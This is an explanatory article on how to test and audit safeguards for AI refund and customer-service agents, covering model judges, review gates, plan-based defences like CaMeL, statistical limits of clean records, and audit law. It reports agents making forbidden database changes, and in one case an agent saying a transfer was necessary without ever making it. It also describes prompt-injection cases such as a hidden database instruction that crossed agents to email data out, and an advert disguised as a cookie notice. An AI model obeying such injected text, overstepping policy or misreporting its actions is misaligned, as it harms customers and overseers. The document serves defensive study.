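The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The commit check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% and with the judge on 78.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed native scoring, and these made up most of its disagreements with native scoring. In one of those 929 conversations, the agent cancelled a flight at the customer's request even though the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely.

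Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, and 55 that were fully correct. The table shows the results when the judges could read the whole transcript.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
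| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Commit check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judge. It made the stronger judge so strict that it marked most of the correct conversations as failures. A shop that used this judge to approve refunds would block the improper ones but also refuse most customers with valid claims.

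The commit check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the test guaranteed that result. The check used the answer key to find out whether a task called for a change, and Im counted a change as forbidden only if the key did not expect one. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for requests the shop always refuses, but not for refund requests, because only some of them deserve payment.

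The commit check also does not examine the content of a change. The human reviewers found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task required a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A refund of 250 dollars instead of 150 would also pass. Native scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it needs a complete answer key, which the shop won't have for real customers.

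No method was good at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, after weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations, and no method beat that. The two human reviewers, Im and a colleague, also found the question hard, agreeing on 74% of the conversations even after meeting to settle the criteria.

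### Why the gates had no clear effect

Im also tested gates in which GPT-4.1 mini reviewed each change before the agent made it. The mildest version only recorded objections. A second version had the agent retry up to twice, then let the last attempt through. The strictest version blocked a change that still failed and ended the conversation by handing it to a person.

Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations: 19.3% in the airline tasks and 0.8% in the retail tasks. The strictest gate produced no statistically significant reduction. With GPT-4.1 mini as the airline agent, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the gate and four only with it, which could be chance. With GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the gate seemed to do harm. 17 decisions were right only without the gate and four were right only with it, but this difference was also not significant after Im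 corrected for the number of comparisons.

The recordings suggest that one reason is the shortened conversation given to the reviewing model, which contained only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result. The reviewer rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the gate then ended the conversation. In another, the shortened version left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Tool results were longer than 800 characters in 59.4% of retail cases and 27.5% of airline cases, which fits the worse results in retail. Im traced the fault in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall difference it caused.

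The experiment is therefore weak evidence against gates in general. It tested one design, in which the reviewer was a small model and the information it received had a fault. The gates in Soteria and FORGE, which did better on similar airline tasks, applied fixed rules.

The fault also shows that inspection can do more than confirm that the code calls the judge. The 800-character limit was in the gate's code, so an inspector could have asked what information it would cut off. An inspector may not know how long the retail system's replies usually are, but a log of a few days' traffic would show that. Finding this fault before deployment would have required both inspection and monitoring, but not predicting the judge's answers.

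### A verifier that follows the whole procedure

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide gives its judge, a verifier model, a more structured task. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into a graph of steps, and people check the graph. For a refund, the steps might be to identify the customer, look up the order, confirm the delivery date and get the customer's agreement. Each time the customer writes, the verifier reads the conversation, finds the first incomplete step and prompts the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out from scratch each time.

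The verifier's instructions are to accept a customer's word about what the customer wants, but to accept only a tool result as proof that the customer is eligible. The verifier should therefore reject a customer's claim to have bought travel insurance unless the booking record confirms it.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs succeeded. For comparison, they also tested the agent alone and with PolicyGuard, an earlier verifier that reviews only proposed database changes.

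| Tasks | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom policy consists mostly of steps in a fixed order, such as testing a customer's connection before suggesting a repair. A verifier that runs only when the database changes can do little there, because the agent may already have skipped several steps, or the task may not need any change. In retail, where order matters less, the gains were too small to be statistically significant.

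In 20 airline tasks, a simulated customer tried to talk the agent into breaking the policy. These attempts succeeded 8.7% of the time with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20.0% without a verifier. Each system faced only 80 attempts, so the gap between the two verifiers may be due to chance. If one persuasive customer in 12 could get an improper refund, the shop would also want a fixed limit on the refund amount.

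The agent also sometimes succeeded in these tests without following the full procedure. In 160 telecom runs, it reached the right outcome 142 times but met every procedural requirement in only 90. Of the 18 runs with the wrong outcome, ten ended because the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a person when the policy allowed a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made it. Kang and colleagues warn against reading these counts as the verifier's error rate, since the counts cover only how failed runs ended.

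Some of PolicyGuide's weaknesses come from ordinary code rather than the verifier's judgement. The software blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then stops blocking changes until the customer writes again. In a stress test, Kang and colleagues forced the agent to repeat a blocked change immediately, between one and ten times, and all 182 repeats went through. The software also lets the agent continue if the verifier crashes. Kang and colleagues describe this version as advisory and suggest stricter settings for companies that need them. An inspector could have found both behaviours by reading the code, but measuring the 8.7% required running the system.

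The verifier is also expensive. It added between 34 and 56 cents per conversation, and conversations took more than five times as long.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

A developer can design the code to limit the harm from a model's wrong verdict. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) first checks each action against fixed rules and uses a model to judge only the cases that the rules leave uncertain. The software then applies the stricter of the two verdicts. If the model doesn't respond, the software sends the action to a person for review.

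AgentTrust also checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website. Using its fixed rules, the system gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases. Yang also designed those cases, so the system could perform worse on other people's agents.

The shop could combine its rules and a judge in the same way:

```
def handle_refund(order_id, amount):
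    total = already_refunded(order_id) + amount
    if total > 200 and not approved_by_person(order_id, total):
        return "Refused: a person must approve this refund."
    if judge_claim(order_id) != "genuine":
        return "Refused: a person will review this claim."
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

An inspector can work out what follows from each answer judge_claim might return, but can't predict which one it will return. Any answer other than "genuine" stops the payment. "Genuine" allows the payment only if the total is at most 200 dollars or a person has approved it. A customer who fools the judge every time can therefore get no more than 200 dollars per order without approval.

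If the programmer had instead let the judge's answer replace a person's approval, a fooled judge could release any amount. The two versions might behave identically for months if nobody tried to deceive the judge, but reading the code would reveal the difference at once. A scan can therefore show the limits on what an agent's behaviour can cause, even though it can't predict that behaviour. The claim that scans can't detect behaviour is too broad.

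### Instructions, training and the model's internal activity

Reading the code is much less informative when the safeguard is part of the agent's own model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 prompt injection tests against each of five models in the same multi-agent system. With no defence outside the model, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A scan of the surrounding software would have produced much the same report for each model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result does not show immunity, because the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the model.

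Putting a better procedure in the prompt may not help much either. Kang and colleagues removed PolicyGuide's verifier and gave the agent the whole graph of steps in its prompt. The share of telecom tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 25.0% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On retail tasks, the share fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. A scan would have found a complete and carefully checked procedure in the prompt, but the agent often failed to follow it.

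A monitor can check a model's internal calculations as well as its output. A language model computes many intermediate values as it produces text, and software can search them for patterns associated with, for example, deception or following an outsider's instructions. Such a monitor might raise an alarm before the model makes a tool call, or when the text looks harmless. The shop has no access to these values if it uses a model through another company's service, so the model's provider would have to run the monitor.

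A monitor that interprets a model's internal activity can also be wrong. A code scan could confirm that the provider runs the monitor and acts on its alarms, but measuring how often it misses something or raises a false alarm would require tests on known cases. The monitor couldn't determine whether the customer had dropped the mug, because that fact isn't in the model. It is therefore safer to use the monitor alongside the fixed limit than in place of it.

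### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, decides what the agent may do before any model reads untrusted text, so it doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it builds on a two-model design he proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but never reads emails or web pages. A quarantined model that can't use tools reads those instead.

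In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to process the day's return emails. The plan might be:

```
for email in get_return_emails():
    claim = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order and amount", email)
    process_refund(claim.order_id, claim.amount)
```

An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, runs only these steps. If an email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, that instruction may determine what the quarantined model returns, but the model can return only an order number and an amount, and no step in the plan sends a customer list.

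The email could still change the amount to 2,000 dollars. Willison's original design had this flaw, and CaMeL addresses it by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels, as in taint analysis. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The shop's policy could refuse any refund whose amount came from an email, so the plan would have to take the price from the order record.

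Like Progent's, these guarantees depend on the user being honest, so CaMeL suits jobs that the shop's own staff start, not live chats with customers. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who get too many approval requests will stop reading them.

The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all using CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents to run followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step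 that emailed the data to the attacker.

The repair sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator's request becomes "send the attached text", and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the attachment. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another inside an instruction.

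### Inspecting a plan, and its cost

CaMeL also brings inspection closer to the agent's behaviour, because the plan is code written before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts each plan into a diagram of the states it can pass through, then uses a standard verification program to search for a path that breaks a rule. If the program finds one, the privileged model receives the path and tries to repair the plan. Soteria also checks plans, but its agent, unlike CaMeL's interpreter, can depart from them.

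Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in full before the plan ran. The other six depended partly or wholly on facts available only at runtime, such as who had access to a shared file at that moment. As with Soteria, checking the plan also made it possible to require later actions, such as resolving or escalating any security incident the agent records.

An agent completes fewer tasks when its plan is fixed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that an early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. In the 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL lowered success on a set of multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Sending instructions and data separately lowered those two models' success by less than one additional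 point. Better models seem to write plans that need less correction, so the loss may continue to shrink.

It may also be higher in ordinary use than on AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for instance because a website asks the user to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. The benchmark is designed to target this weakness, but handling a customer complaint can easily require a change of plan too.

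One answer is to write a plan with many branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and covered events such as a pop-up or a failed click. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

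However, a plan with branches again depends on the model's judgement to choose between them. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attack made the system choose the wrong step from those already in the plan. Similarly, if the shop's plan were to pay when a photograph showed damage and refuse otherwise, a convincing fake would lead to payment, and only the limit of 200 dollars per order would contain the loss.

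## How much a record without violations proves

Nobody can tell from reading code how a model judge will answer or whether an agent will follow its prompt. For those safeguards, the shop has to rely on experience. Suppose its agent has handled 1,000 refund requests and the monitor has reported no violations. The agent could still commit violations often enough to cause trouble every day.

### The rule of three

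Let p be the probability that a request leads to a violation. Assume that p is the same for every request and that the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. Each request is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n requests are all clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A long clean record would be surprising if p were large. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

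p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when it never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing software trained by trial and error, needs about 45 clean runs to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

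| Clean requests | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations a day at 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

The shop's 1,000 clean requests are therefore consistent with as many as 30 violations a day if it later handles 10,000 requests a day, though the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that a rate above 0.3% would produce a clean record of this length less than one time in 20.

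The shop also has to count only the requests that the approval rule covers. If 50 of the 1,000 were for more than 200 dollars, the rule had only 50 chances to fail, and the limit is about 6% of large refunds. If those 50 came from five customers who each repeated the same request ten times, the shop has closer to five independent trials, and the limit rises to about 45%. Singh (2026) likewise warns in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated actions within one test episode do not count as additional independent trials.

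### Why agents often break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and be handled by the same system. A model update breaks that assumption, and drift in the settings can too. The 1,000 clean requests then came from an agent the shop no longer runs, and the count should restart from zero for any safeguard that depends on the model. Customers' behavior also changes, so a record from a quiet spring may be a poor guide to the weeks after Christmas, when many more people return gifts.

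Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose their requests. A message that defeats the judge may be so unusual that ordinary customers almost never write it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it repeatedly. Singh proves that an assessment without violations, however long, sets no limit on what an attacker with continuing access does afterwards.

The meaning of a clean result can also depend on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Evaluators start the agent at each step in turn and give it a few tries. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each one. How many attempts could it make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%?

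At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every step, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. The answer then depends on what happens after a failure:

- **The agent returns to the start.** It needs four successes in a row. Any particular run of four has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. A sequence of 169 attempts contains 166 such runs, so the total chance is at most about 1%.
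- **The agent keeps its progress.** It needs any four successes, in any positions. Ten attempts stay below 1%, but with 11 the chance is already about 1.2%.

The same 40 results thus support either 169 attempts or only ten. The lower figure could apply to the shop if a customer who has got past the identity check stays past it and can keep trying to persuade the judge. Both figures also assume that no step is easier in deployment than in the test, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test results can't confirm this.

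An incomplete log weakens the conclusion further. If the monitor detects only a fraction d of violations, the upper limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

A monitor that catches half of all violations raises the shop's limit from 0.3% to 0.6%. If the monitor records only the refund tool, d is zero for payments made through the shell, and even a large number of clean requests is no evidence about those payments. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. Some rules can't be checked on the available records. For example, checking a deadline for approvals requires timestamps, which the public agent recordings that Kekatos and colleagues studied never include.

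When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that medical reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The shop can likewise ask how thoroughly its monitor checks for violations, how many requests the record covers and over what period.

Even a record that contains known failures can leave open how likely new ones are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that bounds the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen yet. Testers update the bound after each run and stop when it falls below a threshold they chose in advance. This is more useful than waiting for a perfect record, but it also assumes that the inputs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

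### Sending a refund that the gate must refuse

For the fixed 200-dollar limit, the shop doesn't have to wait for a customer to test the gate. It can send the 201-dollar test refund, in four steps:

1. Send a 201-dollar refund without approval to the deployed gate, with a unique identifier. A test program should make the tool call, because the model might decline to make it, and then the gate would have nothing to refuse.
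2. Find the refusal in the gate's log under that identifier.
3. Check the payment provider's records to confirm that no money moved, after waiting long enough for a delayed payment to appear.
4. Have a person approve the same refund, send it again and confirm that the money arrives.

The third step is needed because the gate's log counts only as a claim. Toyoda and colleagues' guardscope likewise labels every result as self-reported and unverified when it runs without its kernel sensor.

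Without the fourth step, the test would also pass if the test account were closed or the connection to the payment provider were down.

A successful test proves that, at that moment and on that route, the check was loaded and set to block, and that the refusal took effect. Reading the code extends this result to other amounts. The comparison in the code treats 201, 900 and 2,000 dollars alike, so if the gate is running the code the inspector read, one refusal is good evidence that it would refuse all three. Without the code, the refusal would not rule out an exception for, say, amounts above 1,000 dollars.

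One refusal is almost no evidence that a model judge will refuse other false claims. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of false claims that the judge accepts. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the shop would need to test the judge on about 3,000 varied false claims and have it refuse all of them. Even then, the limit would hold only if real false claims resembled the invented ones.

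The test can also miss a fault in part of the system. Suppose the shop runs its gate on ten servers, and one of them has an old version without the check. A test that reaches a server at random has a 90% chance of missing the fault. The shop would need 29 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it, but only ten if it tested each server directly. The test account must have no special exemptions, or the result will apply only to that account. The test also doesn't cover routes that avoid the gate.

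A test result also goes out of date. If someone switches the gate to log-only mode an hour after the test, the shop will not know until the next one. Testing daily limits this period to about a day, provided the gate is still in log-only mode when the next test runs. Ordinary monitoring would reveal the problem only after a customer asked for a large refund and the agent paid it without approval.

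### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether a safeguard, which they call a control, would work and whether it did work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, requires auditors to test both. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a control has an effective design if it would meet its objective when people operated it as prescribed, and it has operating effectiveness if it operates as designed.

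The standard defines two corresponding kinds of deficiency. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when it would fail to meet its objective even if it worked as designed, for example because a programmer wrote 20000 instead of 200. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, for example because an administrator left the gate in log-only mode.

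| Auditor's question | Evidence for the refund rule | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Would the control meet its objective if it worked as designed? | The written policy, the gate's code and the list of routes to the payment provider | Whether the gate was running and blocking |
| Did the control work as designed during the period? | Refusal tests, the history of the gate's settings, and the gate's log matched against payments | Whether it will keep working, and whether the policy itself is right |

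Code inspection mostly supplies evidence of design, and runtime records mostly supply evidence of operation. The division isn't exact, because finding every route to the payment provider may require reading live settings. Auditors also combine the two kinds of evidence in a walkthrough, where they follow one transaction, such as a refund, through the company's actual systems from beginning to end and question staff at important points.

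AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they usually provide, from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough on its own. A refusal test comes close to performing the control again, since the tester runs a case through the gate already knowing the correct result.

Under the standard, an auditor who finds no errors in a company's accounts can't infer from this that a control works, and must test the control itself. The errors the control is meant to stop may not have arisen. Likewise, the shop's record may be clean only because no customer has asked for a large refund. The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective.

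Tests also provide stronger evidence when they cover a longer period or take place close to the date of the company's own assessment. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. The shop could likewise vary the time, amount and test account of its refusal tests.

Under the standard, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control once may rely on the result in later years if the program has not changed and the company keeps good control over changes and access. The auditor must also consider the data and settings that the program uses, and must repeat the original test after a suitable period. In one of the PCAOB's examples, a control that assumes all amounts are positive stops working when negative amounts appear. This approach suits the shop's comparison with 200 well, as long as the auditor checks the setting that contains the limit. It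 does not suit a model judge, because an unchanged model can still judge the next customer's message wrongly.

Technology companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the computer platform on which METR, a non-profit, tests AI models. The accountant concluded that METR had suitably designed its security controls as of August 1, 2025. In the accountant's opinion, the design would achieve its aims "if its controls operated effectively" and if AWS, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own, which the accountant did not examine. The report also warns that its conclusions about the design could become out of date if conditions change.

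According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report must include an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a stated period and describe the accountant's tests and their results. If a supplier of agent gateways offered the shop only a Type 1 report, the shop would have an independent opinion on the gateway's design but not on whether it had blocked anything. Even a Type 2 report would cover only the supplier's controls, so the shop would still have to check that its own refund rule was loaded and set to deny.

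### What AI laws require as evidence

Recent American state laws require evidence mainly from the companies that build the most powerful models, not from businesses like the shop. According to DLA Piper (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish transparency reports and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

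Most of this evidence comes from the developer itself. A published framework is closest to evidence of design, since it describes what the developer intends to do. Incident reports are evidence about operation, but like any log of violations, they include only what was detected. Illinois requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring will learn of fewer incidents, so an absence of reports could mean good safeguards or bad detection.

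Illinois also requires an independent audit. California and New York dropped proposed audit requirements from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a possible next phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what developers disclose.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may impose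 security measures such as review on its own premises.

The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and audits
- any material deviations, with an explanation
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed

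The Act's audit provision does not specify what kind of evidence auditors must examine, such as source code, runtime logs or refusal tests, and it does not distinguish between design and operating effectiveness. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. If they follow the approach in AS 2201, they will test whether safeguards operated and won't rely on interviews alone. But that standard concerns financial reporting, so it may not apply.

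How much a record without violations proves also depends on what the developer promised. The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Suppose one developer commits to blocking any unapproved change to its monitoring software, and another commits only to reviewing its monitoring regularly. An auditor could test the first promise by attempting an unapproved change. For the second, minutes of the review meetings might be enough. Readers should be able to tell which kind of evidence the auditor used, because the developer must publish the audit report, including the section on methods. However, the developer may redact parts to protect trade secrets or security.

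The European Union's AI Act deals with runtime records more directly. Article 12 requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and both must monitor the systems in use. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

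An agent that only issues refunds would probably fall outside the high-risk class. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly states what purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks, and requires specific entries only for certain biometric systems. A company could therefore keep logs for six months and still lack the approval records or independent payment data that an auditor would need to determine whether a safeguard worked.
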